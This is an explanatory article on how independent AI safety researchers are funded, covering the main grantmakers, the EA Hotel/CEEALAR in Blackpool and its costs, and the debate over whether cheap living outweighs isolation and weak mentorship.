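# Grant-funded independent AI safety research from low-cost places

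## Who pays for independent AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of goals their makers didn't intend. Many AI safety researchers work at AI companies, universities, government institutes or nonprofit research groups. Others are independent researchers, who work without the support of an employer or university and live on savings or on a grant that covers their expenses for a few months to a year.

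Grant money runs out quickly. How long it lasts, called the researcher's runway, depends on the size of the grant and the local cost of living. The field's main hubs, the San Francisco Bay Area and London, are expensive, so some people argue that independent researchers should live somewhere cheaper, either in a lower-cost country or at a place such as CEEALAR, a residential centre in Blackpool, England, that opened in 2018 as the EA Hotel. How much a researcher gains by moving depends partly on who funds the work and on what terms.

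Independent researchers work much as doctoral students do. They read the literature, work on proofs or run experiments on AI models, and publish papers or posts on specialist sites such as the Alignment Forum. Some work independently because they looked for a job and didn't find one. Some have a research idea that no employer is hiring for. Others are leaving another profession and need time to study and produce work they can show. Funders support this last group with what they call career-transition grants, which cover living costs while a person studies, does research or looks for work in the new field.

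### The Long-Term Future Fund

From 2017 to 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a well-known funder of independent AI safety research. It grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Donors pooled their money, and a small group of managers, most of whom had other work in the field, chose which applicants to support. According to *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime*, an announcement from the fund's middle years, the managers would consider grants from $1,000 to $500,000 or more, including for scholarships and career exploration.

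Over its life the fund made more than 820 grants to individuals and organisations, worth just under $35M in total, or about $42,000 each on average (Lundin 2026, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*). The spending was uneven, with about 40% of the grants paid out in the sixteen months from January 2022 to April 2023. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, reporting for the managers, counted 327 grants worth $12.16M in that period. The managers then accepted only 37.4% of applications, a rate that counts the applications they rejected at first sight as part of the total.

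EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a report in which the fund managers explained their decisions, records a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi for a year of independent research. Shimi had finished a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing in 2020 and wanted to move into AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Shimi planned to survey existing work and look for a precise definition of "goal-directedness", a term that researchers used loosely. Adam Gleave, who assessed the application, set a fairly high standard for long-term independent research because it is hard to be productive in isolation. Gleave thought Shimi met that standard. The doctorate was evidence that Shimi could work with little oversight, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was informally mentoring Shimi for about an hour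 a week. Shimi also wanted a job at an organisation but was finding one hard to get during the pandemic. Gleave's main worry was that Shimi's earlier papers had drawn only six citations.

The same round included $35,000 for John Wentworth, who already had a reputation among alignment researchers. He wanted to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the claim that different minds and learning systems will settle on the same high-level concepts as they learn about the world. Four of the six managers gave his application the highest possible score. Shimi's grant was a bridge to a job, while Wentworth's paid for an existing research programme that had no institution around it. This difference affects where a person might live, because someone looking for a job needs to meet employers and someone working on a theory may not.

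The managers closed the LTFF in 2026. The EA Forum index page *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) dates the announcement to 11 August. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave several reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (calebp, 2026). Few others made grants in AI safety when the LTFF began, but by 2026 a number of funders ran large programmes, some of them for career transitions. The managers also had other work that they thought was more valuable. Finally, Parikh doubted that full-time grant assessors stay close enough to the research to form deep views of their own.

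Another reason concerns independent researchers directly. Some of the grants that most excited Parikh, including grants to individuals, were legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. These grants took disproportionate time and carried disproportionate risk, and Parikh had begun to let the charity's constraints shape which applications to consider. None of this implies that independent research had failed, and the fund still had about $3.7M. The managers kept roughly $2.8M to distribute themselves, mostly through a new platform, Lightcone Commons, and assigned about $0.9M to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

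Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, a pooled fund like the LTFF, is closing as well. Since 2023, Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had directed its money for reducing global catastrophic risks only through those two funds.

### Who funds individuals now

The Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team under Lowe Lundin, is the closest replacement for the LTFF. Individuals can apply at any time, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives the usual grant size as $10,000 to $150,000, rarely above $300,000. The fund practises hits-based giving, which means it backs many risky projects, expecting most to return little and a few large successes to make up for the rest. Its seed grant of about $1M would cover only about twenty grants of $50,000, but the team is trying to raise much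 more.

Lone researchers are eligible for the new fund, but they are not its top priority. Lundin argues that the field already has plenty of courses, fellowships and study grants for developing people, but lacks new organisations able to absorb the philanthropic money on its way. An applicant who may one day found an organisation fits that argument better than one who wants to spend a year working alone on a problem. The team's first quarterly report, which Lundin promised before the end of 2026, should make it clearer how the team weighs the two in practice.

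In Lightcone Commons, each funder keeps its own budget and decides what to support, rather than contributing to a single budget run by one committee. Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager, launched it in the summer of 2026 and described how it works in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026). Evaluators rank applications by how they would spend the money if they alone decided. Each funder then decides how much to trust each evaluator, or picks projects directly. When two funders want the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one would give it up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15M to $25M. The tentative list of contributors in Habryka's announcement included $10M from Jaan Tallinn, on condition that others matched it, and about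 $5M from Dustin Moskovitz.

Individuals anywhere may apply, with few exceptions. If the platform's staff judge the work charitable, they provide fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives the donation and passes it on. This removes part of the legal difficulty that Parikh described. By mid-November Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were settled. Rounds follow every three months, and the timetable can be hard on people without savings. Someone who applied the day after the August deadline would hear in late January 2027, five months later, and might wait another month for the money. Some funders give selected people a budget for immediate grants, which should shorten the wait for the projects those people choose.

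Larger and steadier money comes from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its *Career development and transition funding* programme accepts applicants from any country and at any career stage, and covers graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and periods of exploration. For several weeks from May 2026, Coefficient Giving assessed applications with BlueDot Impact, a British nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, but made the final decisions itself.

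Bryce Cai, a co-founder of a computational biology company, is one of the past recipients Coefficient Giving profiles. Cai received three to six months of support, which covered living expenses and a week's visit to Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. Cai planned to work alone through introductory AI safety projects, but dropped the plan after receiving an internship offer from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that later hired Cai full-time. Cai estimates that the move would have come several months later without the grant, which suggests that the grant sped up the career change rather than caused it. Funders tend to publicise their successes, so cases like this are weak evidence of how often such grants work.

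BlueDot also makes its own grants. Its *Career Transition Grants* lists $5.3M awarded across 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. Recipients must work on the transition full-time and may not hold even a part-time job. BlueDot gives them regular check-ins and advice, but generally does not fund master's degrees or doctorates. Its *Rapid Grants*, which are smaller, lists $4.3M across 1,359 grants, an average of about $3,200, with a current maximum of $20,000 per grant. Rapid Grants can cover living costs, but the typical one would support a person for a month or two at best.

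| Programme | Size of grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund (EA Funds) | Usually $10,000–$150,000 | No target published at launch |
| Lightcone Commons (Habryka) | No fixed range | About two months after each deadline |
| Career development and transition funding (Coefficient Giving) | No fixed range | Six weeks, as a general aim |
| Career Transition Grants (BlueDot) | $20,000–$200,000 | About two weeks |
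| Rapid Grants (BlueDot) | Up to $20,000 | About five days |

Some of these offers depend on where the researcher lives. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, among them India, China and Russia. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* warns that payments to Russia and India are close to impossible. India matters most here because it is a large, inexpensive country with many people trained in computing. A researcher who hopes to make a grant last longer by living there may be unable to receive it.

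### How funders set the amount

Applicants normally propose an amount first. Coefficient Giving asks for an approximate budget of no more than half a page. BlueDot asks for a simple budget that states the amount, the duration and what the money would change, then agrees on a sum with the applicant based on "your plan and needs".

The LTFF's managers often compared a grant request with about 70% of what they estimated the applicant could earn in industry in the place where the applicant planned to work. They wanted to pay people fairly without attracting those who only wanted easy money. They usually left a request close to that figure unchanged. Under this rule, moving from San Francisco to a cheap town could lower the figure as well as the applicant's rent.

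In the 2021 round, the managers gave a doctoral student at Oxford a supplement to a stipend of £15,000 a year, for such things as home office equipment and a cleaning service. Gleave estimated in the EA Funds report that an extra $20,000 a year would free up two to eight more productive hours a week for a student in that position, at $50 to $200 per hour gained. Gleave would be very keen to pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, but leaned against paying $200. By that reasoning, a researcher who saves money by cooking, cleaning and working at a bad desk may lose research time worth more than the saving.

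Recipients must tell Coefficient Giving about any other income or funding they receive during the grant period, and it may then change the amount or length of the grant. BlueDot requires recipients who find a full-time job to return any money they have left, including what they saved by living frugally.

Low living costs can give one researcher more time or let a funder support more people, depending on how the applicant writes the budget. A $60,000 grant lasts one year at $5,000 a month and two years at $2,500 a month, provided the funder agrees to the longer period. A researcher who plans to live on $2,500 a month and wants only one year would ask for $30,000, leaving the funder another $30,000 to spend on someone else.

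Some grant budgets include large expenses besides living costs, such as computing time for experiments. But rent, food and insurance make up most of the request for a researcher who works mainly with pen and paper or on small models. This raises the question of whether such researchers should live somewhere cheap.

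## The case for living somewhere cheap

The main argument for living cheaply is that the same grant lasts longer. A researcher can estimate how much longer with a simple formula:

months = (grant − fixed costs) ÷ monthly spending

Fixed costs, such as a laptop or computing time, don't depend on where the researcher lives. If they take up $6,000 of a $30,000 grant, the remaining $24,000 lasts 6 months at $4,000 a month and 12 months at $2,000. If the researcher in the cheaper place also spends $3,000 on trips to a hub, the 12 months fall to 10.5. The move would gain no time if the trips cost $12,000.

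Computing costs don't fall with rent, so people who run large experiments gain less by moving. If the same researcher had $18,000 of fixed costs, the remaining $12,000 would last 3 months in the expensive place and 6 in the cheap one. The move would add 3 months of work instead of 6.

The formula also assumes that the grant stays the same size. If the funder bases the grant on the applicant's budget, the saving may go to the funder instead. Many advocates of cheap living have made their case to donors, and they count this saving as a benefit too.

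### More time and fewer distractions

In 2018 Greg Colbourn bought a 17-bedroom hotel in Blackpool, a seaside resort in north-west England, for £130,000. The town's economy had declined and its property was very cheap. In *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years* (2018), he offered people working on EA projects free rooms, meals, cleaning and laundry, plus about £30 a week for other spending. Residents could study, do research or start an organisation, in AI safety or any other field that EA supports.

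Colbourn expected each resident to cost £5,700 a year. The building had cost about £7,500 a room, so a landlord who wanted a 7% return would have charged about £45 per person per month. Most of the budget went on food, bills and staff. Colbourn guessed that Manchester cost twice as much to live in as Blackpool, and that London probably cost twice as much again. A frugal person might manage in London on £15,000 a year, but a donor's money would then buy only about a third as much time. Colbourn also thought the hotel would save residents one or two hours of chores a day. Someone in London would therefore have to be about four times as productive as the average resident to be as good a use of the money. This comparison leaves out any effect of location on the quality of the work.

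Colbourn estimated that living in a shared house in Blackpool without staff would cost even less, about £3,500 per person per year, or £2,800 if the tenants ate mostly bread, porridge, rice and other very cheap food. But the tenants would lose a few working hours a week to cooking and cleaning, so Colbourn thought a donor should pay somewhat less for a place in such a house.

Colbourn also wanted residents to work for long periods without having to apply for money, teach or take unrelated jobs. Two years seemed long enough to study a subject in depth, but short enough that people wouldn't become dependent on the hotel. Residents' only formal commitment was a pledge to work towards doing the most good they could, though Colbourn considered asking for a one-page progress report every three months. Colbourn had procrastinated through most of a PhD, but had discovered 3D printing in that time,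 which later became a business. Some residents would probably drift, and Colbourn accepted that risk because each place cost so little.

Researchers whose money lasts longer are also under less pressure to show quick results. An applicant to Lightcone Commons can wait five months for a decision, so someone with a six-month grant might have to apply for the next one almost immediately. With enough money for a year, the same person could work for six months before applying and have some results to show. This matters most for theoretical research, where a person may spend months on an idea before knowing whether it is any good.

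Colbourn admitted that Blackpool is fairly dull outside the holiday season, but saw this as an advantage because there would be fewer distractions. Colbourn and several housemates had moved to Manchester because so much went on there, then rarely left the house. The hotel would be more like a monastery than a party house, with shared meals for company.

After three months at the hotel, Matt Goldenberg, who had lived in group houses in the San Francisco Bay Area, argued in *The Case for the EA Hotel* (2019) that people judge their standard of living by comparison with those around them. Being frugal had felt like a sacrifice in San Francisco, but Goldenberg was happier in Blackpool on much less money. This is one person's experience, and people who would hate Blackpool are unlikely to go. But David Moss, who lived in the town for just over a year, largely because of the hotel, also said in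 a comment on Colbourn's *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof* (2025) that it was very pleasant, and preferable to London even apart from the cost.

### People whom funders overlook

Goldenberg's main argument was that people with no track record find it hard to get a grant, and without a grant it is hard to build a track record. Goldenberg called this the "chasm". Grantmakers didn't have time to examine hundreds of small projects by unknown people, and they were reluctant to take risks. A cheap enough place, however, can admit people first and assess them later.

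Goldenberg compared the hotel with the Founder Institute, a programme for people starting their first company. Goldenberg said the programme accepts most applicants, then sets them demanding tasks, and only about 30% graduate. Similarly, the hotel's managers held weekly check-ins with residents, and they would learn more from watching someone work for three months than from reading an application. One reader of Goldenberg's essay added that willingness to move to Blackpool is some evidence of commitment, though weak, since someone who mainly wanted easy money would probably look elsewhere.

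CEEALAR (2025) still makes this argument. In an appeal for donations that November, the charity described three groups that funders tend to miss: founders with very early projects, career changers without the right credentials, and researchers whose ideas don't fit existing categories. The last group is the most relevant to independent AI safety research. A person with an unusual theory may have no senior researcher to vouch for it, and may need several months to produce anything that others can judge. One commenter on the appeal thought the movement lacks somewhere to work "without constantly performing for funders".

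Readers of Goldenberg's essay raised some objections. One asked why people couldn't build a record in ordinary jobs first and move into EA work later, though another participant had been surprised by how often people who tried this never came back. A third worried that the hotel gave residents an excuse to avoid the harder task of finding work outside EA. A fourth said that only a few residents were founding projects and that many seemed to be studying or blogging. This last objection is weaker for AI safety, where a project often consists of research.

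The comparison with start-ups is less convincing. Investors can see a successful company's customers and revenue, but good theoretical research may go unrecognised for years. Staff who live with a researcher can judge effort and character more easily than the quality of the ideas. The funding gap is also narrower than it was in 2019, and someone without a track record can now use one of BlueDot's rapid grants to produce a first result at home. A cheap residence still helps people who need several months or have nowhere quiet to work.

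### What CEEALAR offers now

The hotel became a charity called CEEALAR and has since expanded into the building next door. It now concentrates on reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, and AI safety is a large part of this. CEEALAR's application page describes a community of 15 to 20 residents. They pay between £0 and £900 a month for a private or shared room and vegan food, depending on what they can afford. Some also receive a stipend for other living costs, based on their finances and how important the staff think their project is. The charity doesn't require credentials and usually decides on applications within two weeks.

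CEEALAR's highest charge, £900 a month, is about $1,200 at the exchange rate in its appeal. A resident who paid that and lived on $2,000 a month would have about $800 left for everything else, so the lower budget in the illustration above is realistic in Blackpool. A resident who paid nothing could make a grant last much longer, although the charity might reasonably expect someone with a $30,000 grant to contribute.

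The terms are less generous than in 2018. Colbourn offered up to two years, but a first stay is now limited to six weeks. Residents can then apply for extensions of up to three months at a time, to a maximum of twelve months, and staff consider their progress when deciding. This lets CEEALAR try out more people without committing much money to any of them. It also brings back some of the pressure that Colbourn wanted to remove, because new residents have to justify staying almost immediately. Residents now take turns cooking dinner, so they save less time on chores.

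Most residents from abroad come without a visa or on a standard visitor visa, and CEEALAR provides supporting letters. Britain normally lets visitors stay up to six months at a time, so a foreigner who wants to stay the full year usually needs other permission or a break in the middle.

### What a place costs

Each place at CEEALAR cost much more to run by late 2023 than it did at first. Early spending was close to Colbourn's forecast. In a 2019 fundraising pitch, CEEALAR, then called the EA Hotel, reported costs of about £110,400 for 7,600 person-days, or £5,300 per resident per year. Residents had contributed £17,900, so donors paid about £4,400 per resident per year. *How The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research would use additional funding* gives costs of £12,500 a month for 20 people in late 2023, or £7,500 each per year.

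That last figure looks low compared with the official accounts. The Charity Commission for England and Wales's *Financial history* of CEEALAR shows spending of £196,160 in the year to October 2023. For 20 residents, that is about £9,800 each, though the total may include one-off expenses. Spending fell to £165,580 the following year, but CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2023/24* (2025) records an average occupancy of only 56%. If the charity measured this against the 30 people it could then host, it had about 17 residents at a time and spent about £9,900 on each.

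| Period | Basis of the estimate | Cost per resident per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Colbourn's forecast | £5,700 |
| 2018–19 | £110,400 for 7,600 person-days | About £5,300 |
| Late 2023 | £12,500 a month for 20 residents | £7,500 |
| Year to October 2024 | £165,580 for about 17 residents | About £9,900 |
| 2026 (planned) | £270,000 for about 20 residents | £13,500 |

The 2026 figure comes from the November 2025 appeal, which gives a full budget of £270,000. The same appeal puts the 2026 funding gap at £330,000, which it describes as about 90% of the projected budget. These numbers are inconsistent, because the gap is larger than the full budget. Adding the £30,000 the charity urgently needed for its roof doesn't explain the difference. If £330,000 was 90% of the budget, the budget was about £367,000, or more than £18,000 per resident.

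Some of the increase is inflation, and some pays for new activities, including a planned fellowship and hackathons, which would also serve people who don't live there. The early figures were low partly because Colbourn had bought the building and ran the charity without pay. In 2025 CEEALAR appointed Attila Ujvari as its first paid, full-time executive director. A group copying the model would probably have to pay for both a building and a director, so the later costs are a better guide to what it would spend.

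CEEALAR's claims about its price advantage have also become more modest. In 2018, Colbourn estimated that London was roughly three to four times as expensive as Blackpool. By 2025, the charity described its costs as roughly half those of London or San Francisco. That is still a large saving, but a funder could easily lose the benefit if the researcher works more slowly there.

### Repeated shortages of money

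Colbourn paid for the first year and expected to cover a few more if cryptocurrency prices didn't fall too far. By late 2019 the hotel had only about three months' money left. Its income has been uneven since. It received £214,220 in the year to October 2021, £154,650 the next year and £284,500 in the year to October 2024, according to the Charity Commission.

In late 2023, CEEALAR warned that it was at risk of closing after its largest donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, did not support it in that year's round. A large grant arrived in April 2024, and later that year CEEALAR (2024) reported about a year and a half of runway. According to the annual report, low funds were part of the reason for the empty rooms that year. The building and most of the staff cost much the same whether or not the rooms are full, so the empty rooms raised the cost per resident.

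Money soon ran short again. In August 2025 the trustees reported having enough to operate until mid-2026. By November, according to the appeal, they had only about four months of funding left, which would have lasted until around March. The appeal's page on the crowdfunding site Manifund shows $3,226 raised towards a goal of $150,000, some of it from an earlier round of donations.

CEEALAR does not appear to have announced since then how much of the gap it filled, so its finances in late 2026 are unclear. Its website offers places on the terms described above, but anyone thinking of giving up a home to go there has good reason to ask first how many months of funding the charity has. A year's rent in the bank offers more security than a cheap place that might close at short notice.

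### Moving to a cheaper country

Colbourn thought that living in South-East Asia would cost about as little as living at the hotel, and knew a few people in the movement who already lived there. Colbourn chose Blackpool because of personal ties to Britain and because it is in a stable, English-speaking country. Colbourn thought that, to be consistent, the project should also give grants to people who lived cheaply abroad, preferably in groups so that they had company.

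An AI safety office in Serbia gives researchers free desks and colleagues to work alongside, but they have to find their own housing. Serbia's visa rules are also easier for Russian and Chinese citizens than those of many Western countries. The office could suit someone who doesn't want to live with the people they work with, or who can't easily get into Britain or the United States.

Moving to Blackpool can also bring researchers closer to the hubs. In a 2023 reply on Manifund, CEEALAR's operations manager pointed out that many residents come from countries much further from London and Oxford than Blackpool is. For someone from a city with no other AI safety researchers, living in Blackpool means more contact with the field. London is three to four hours away by train, so a resident can attend an event there without paying for an international flight.

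People who move abroad on a grant face three practical problems, the first of which is getting permission to stay. A tourist visa may cover a few weeks or months, but staying a year usually requires a residence permit. Many countries now have visas for remote workers, but these often require proof of a steady income, and a single grant may not count.

Tax can also use up much of the saving. Countries differ on whether a research grant counts as income, and someone who spends more than about half the year in a country often becomes a tax resident there. If the researcher in the earlier illustration had to pay 20% on the whole $30,000, they would owe $6,000, enough to fund three months of work at $2,000 a month.

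Finally, the funder has to be able to send the money, and limits on payments to India and China make it hard to fund researchers in two of the largest countries with low living costs. Free housing avoids part of this problem because the researcher doesn't need a large payment from abroad. A researcher from India who can get a British visitor visa, for example, could live at CEEALAR and would need cash only for travel and personal spending.

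## The case against: isolation, weak feedback and missing mentorship

Making a grant last longer helps only if the researcher uses the time well. Critics of working from low-cost places often warn that researchers outside the hubs will be isolated. This can mean that they become lonely and lose direction, get too little criticism of their work, or have no experienced person to learn from.

When independent researchers feel lonely or lose direction, it is mostly because they have no employer. Nobody sets their deadlines or notices a wasted week, whether they live in London or in a village. Location has more effect on the criticism they get. Although they can post drafts online from anywhere, those who live far from other researchers miss the objections that colleagues raise over lunch. Distance matters most for mentorship, because many of the field's experienced researchers live in or near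 the hubs and are more likely to help people they have met.

### How independent projects go wrong

In *Some advice on independent research* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn guessed, from experience and conversations, how a grant-funded project typically goes. A newcomer proposes an idea, gets a grant and makes some early progress, then runs into obstacles and reduces the project's scope, often more than once. When the money has nearly run out, the researcher publishes unfinished work on a small part of the original question, gets some encouragement and moves on dissatisfied. Hobbhahn's own experience of independent research, alongside a PhD for about a year, was a happy one.

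This could have happened to an independent researcher anywhere. A supervisor might have said in the first month that the idea was too ambitious, but independent researchers have to decide for themselves when to give up, and they often decide too late. Low living costs could make this worse, because someone whose money lasts a year can spend twice as long on a bad idea as someone whose money lasts six months.

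Hobbhahn also noticed an apparent paradox, in that people with the skills to work well alone can often get a job. They need to be able to choose a good problem, keep to a plan and find their own mistakes, which people usually learn from a mentor. Hobbhahn listed several exceptions, including people whose research idea no organisation is pursuing and people who want to live in a particular place. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that few employers would hire remote workers and that moving to another city was unappealing.

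The commenter Jozdien tried to do original work from the start, without knowing the field well enough to tell which ideas were new or which problems were hard. The attempt was useful, but Jozdien became discouraged and put off doing more for a long time.

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth (2021) was more enthusiastic about working alone. Alignment researchers don't agree on how to frame their central problems, so in Wentworth's view the field needs people who aren't committed to the strategies of its senior members. If that is right, a mentor could do harm by steering a newcomer towards an existing approach. But Wentworth also quoted Adam Shimi's warning that people who try a new direction usually end up taking the obvious one, which everyone else has already tried. A newcomer whose work no expert reads may not discover this for months.

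Wentworth wrote mainly for people with a broad, roughly graduate-level technical education. Such readers need less teaching but still need criticism, which posting online may not produce. Experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising, because explaining what is wrong takes a lot of work. They are much more likely to respond to someone who writes to ask for feedback. Regular posting also leads to personal contacts, though this takes a long time, especially outside the Bay Area. Those contacts could also help with funding, since a reference from someone the LTFF's managers trusted was one of the main ways to get a grant.

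By 2023 Hobbhahn had started an AI safety organisation, Apollo Research, and was more sceptical of independent research, seeing it as a temporary solution for a small group of people. Hobbhahn argued that the field needed more organisations, because few people with families or established careers would risk living on grants and many people are more productive in a team. Hobbhahn guessed that there were two to twenty times as many capable people as places for them. The higher figure included those who could contribute within about six months with decent mentorship. These numbers came from intuition, and Hobbhahn admitted to being biased as a founder. The argument applies to working alone in San Francisco as much as in Blackpool.

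### The argument over feedback at the EA Hotel

In 2019, when the EA Hotel was short of money, someone asked on the EA Forum why so few people were donating. A commenter called Kirsten doubted that the residents would do especially good work, because they got too little feedback. Daily or weekly feedback helps people choose the right tasks and find better methods, but many residents were working on very different projects, and they had reason to be nice to one another that a teacher or manager does not have. Kirsten would have worried less if the average resident had already had several years of mentoring in their field, but thought most of them would learn more in a formal programme or a job.

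Toon Alfrink, who managed the hotel, agreed that feedback was extremely important. He gave each resident a 15-minute personal check-in each week, but admitted that this was less than most people would get from a boss and that a hotel manager was unlikely to be an expert in the resident's subject. But he thought EA's mentors might already have as many people as they could handle, in which case it was better to let people work things out for themselves than to have them wait at home for a mentor, which he took to be the real alternative. According to another reply, residents commented on each other's drafts, brainstormed together and gave talks followed by questions. In a recent survey, they averaged 4.6 years of university education and 4.8 years of work experience.

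Fifteen-minute weekly check-ins add up to about 13 hours a year. Shimi had four times as much, an hour a week with Hubinger, who was an expert in the subject. The survey is also inconclusive, because someone with five years' experience in another profession may still be a beginner in alignment. Kirsten replied that the check-ins were probably much less useful than supervision at work, but better than what some PhD programmes offer.

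The two disagreed most about what residents would otherwise do. Kirsten thought that they would study or work outside EA, and that this would teach them more in almost every case. Alfrink accepted that it was true of some people, but thought "almost every case" was an exaggeration. He described three imaginary residents:

- a person with a high-profile career who does independent research instead of taking a job at an international charity that would have led to far more influence
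- a software developer who would have drifted away from EA, but does useful work at the hotel
- an entrepreneurial person who starts an EA organisation instead of taking a mediocre master's degree.

Alfrink counted the person who turned down the charity job as a loss and the other two, the developer and the entrepreneur, as gains. Kirsten thought those two had better options. The developer could work on the project part-time until it was good enough to attract funding, and the hotel would become really useful then. The entrepreneur could join a start-up or apply to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found new charities. Kirsten still agreed that the hotel was better than the alternatives Alfrink had given them.

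These examples support using the hotel to keep people involved in EA more than using it to train researchers. Alfrink described only one resident as doing independent research, and he thought that resident should have gone elsewhere.

Kirsten's alternatives aren't open to everyone. Another commenter, DPiepgrass, lived in a place with no established EA community and had tried working on a project without supervision. It largely failed because the isolation was hard to bear in the long run. DPiepgrass had also looked for a job in an expensive hub without success, and much preferred the idea of paying £10 a day to live somewhere like the hotel. This is one person's account, but it shows that the part-time route can fail for the people who need it. Company might have solved the loneliness, but DPiepgrass would still have needed a supervisor.

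In AI safety, the answer probably depends on the kind of research. Kirsten's argument is strong for programmers who want to run experiments on AI models, because they can learn much of what they need in an ordinary machine learning job, with a manager and a salary. It is weaker for theoretical alignment research, which few ordinary jobs teach. Even then, working alone at home is rarely the only alternative, because people can keep their jobs while they apply for a mentored programme.

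### What a hub offers

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) runs a shared office for AI safety researchers and small organisations, which opened in September 2023. In a funding proposal soon afterwards, its founders argued that London was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, and that policymakers and researchers there were within 30 minutes of each other. Researchers from elsewhere could use the office as a base for short visits. Its users already included Apollo Research, BlueDot and several independent researchers with grants.

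LISA also planned its own research fellowships, with the expert feedback that Kirsten thought the hotel lacked. Fellows would have biweekly meetings with the research director, who was finishing a doctorate in technical AI safety, and would report progress every three months.

The founders pointed to papers written mainly at the office and to residents hired by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Safety Institute. This is weak evidence that location made the difference, because LISA chose mostly people who had already done good research or had a convincing reference, and they might have done well in many places. The same policy means that a newcomer who moves to London can't count on getting a desk, and may end up paying London rent to work alone in a bedroom with few of the benefits of a hub.

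The office is also expensive to run. The most basic version in the proposal would cost $1.22M a year for 120 researchers, or about $10,000 (roughly £8,000) each for a desk and office services. CEEALAR spent about £9,900 per resident in 2023–24, which covered a room and food as well as a workspace.

People in the hubs are also unlikely to visit a researcher in Blackpool. Austin Chen of Manifund donated to CEEALAR, but complained on Colbourn's fundraising page that it was too far away for people from the Bay Area to visit. Another reader asked whether living in Blackpool had made anyone miss a better opportunity elsewhere. CEEALAR's operations manager thought this unlikely, because the opportunities there far outweighed the town's disadvantages, but gave no figures to support this.

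### Company, visits and distant mentors

Living with other researchers is the most direct remedy for loneliness. Camille Berger, who stayed at CEEALAR for a month, reported being more focused and productive than in a long time, and partly credited the silent workspace and motivated colleagues. Shared housing can also cause problems, because housemates who quarrel are also colleagues. One visitor, a friend of CEEALAR's current director, acknowledged this risk but knew of no serious incident.

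Housemates are less reliable as critics. CEEALAR's *Applications Open*, from 2024, describes 12 to 20 residents, each working on their own project. The operations manager had estimated that a third to a half of residents worked on AI safety. That would be four to ten people, and they might include a policy researcher, a theorist and someone learning to program. The charity's current focus on existential risk should help. A commenter on CEEALAR's theory of change favoured a narrower focus partly because strong applicants want to live with people who share their interests and can discuss their ideas.

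Residents could also make blunt criticism easier. In the 2019 discussion, John Maxwell suggested that they write their strongest criticisms of a project anonymously, then have someone read them aloud for discussion.

Researchers can get some expert criticism without moving. Hobbhahn recommended writing two or three pages on the project's goal, planned steps and related research, then sending them to more senior people before starting. Researchers who send the plan too early will get only obvious points in reply, but those who wait too long may waste weeks on something that was never going to work. Hobbhahn also advised researchers to look for collaborators and to commit to publishing their results, even if nothing worked.

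Another option is to live cheaply for most of the year and spend a few weeks in a hub. A mentored fellowship can pay for the visit. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* offered a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, help with accommodation and travel, and a desk at LISA. Pivotal promised each summer 2026 fellow a weekly meeting with a mentor, weekly support from a research manager and about 25 peers. Around 70% of recent fellows continued on funded extensions of up to six months. ERA's *About the Fellowship* describes a mentored programme in Cambridge that is open to any adult, whatever their qualifications. After one of these programmes, a researcher could move somewhere cheap with a well-chosen problem and an expert to write to.

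Mentored programmes can also take place far from the main hubs. AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month fellowship in Cape Town that ended in April 2026. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the ten fellows had mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT, the University of Toronto and other institutions. But only about one applicant in 100 got a place. Remote meetings let mentors reach people in more places but don't give them more time, so Alfrink's point about the shortage of mentors still holds.

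Experienced researchers working in low-cost places would help with the lack of mentorship. A participant in an online discussion of AI safety grants argued that $150,000 a year could pay for three leading professors at Eastern European universities. Another was confident that funders would support a top professor who asked for $50,000 a year, but said that such people weren't applying. Such professors wouldn't need much supervision, and some might mentor others nearby.

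BlueDot supervises people who receive its career-transition grants, including those who live far from a hub. Recipients send a short weekly update on what they produced, what evidence they gathered, how their thinking changed and what they need to decide. They talk regularly with a contact at BlueDot, who questions their assumptions and helps them continue, change or narrow the plan. At the end they write a short report.

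This should prevent much of the drift that Hobbhahn described, because someone would hear about an obstacle within a week or so. But the contact may know little about the recipient's research topic. BlueDot may introduce recipients to people with the right expertise, but only if it thinks this would be useful and is able to, so a theorist could get good advice on managing the project and still have nobody to check the theory.

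### CEEALAR's planned fellowship

When CEEALAR appointed Attila Ujvari in 2025, the charity announced it would develop from a residence into an incubator with more mentorship. In its appeal that November, it proposed a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people with experience in policy, technical work, law or operations. Fellows would have mentors, hear talks by experts and meet others in the field. CEEALAR also planned mentorship through partner organisations and regular staff check-ins for residents. These plans would address much of Kirsten's criticism.

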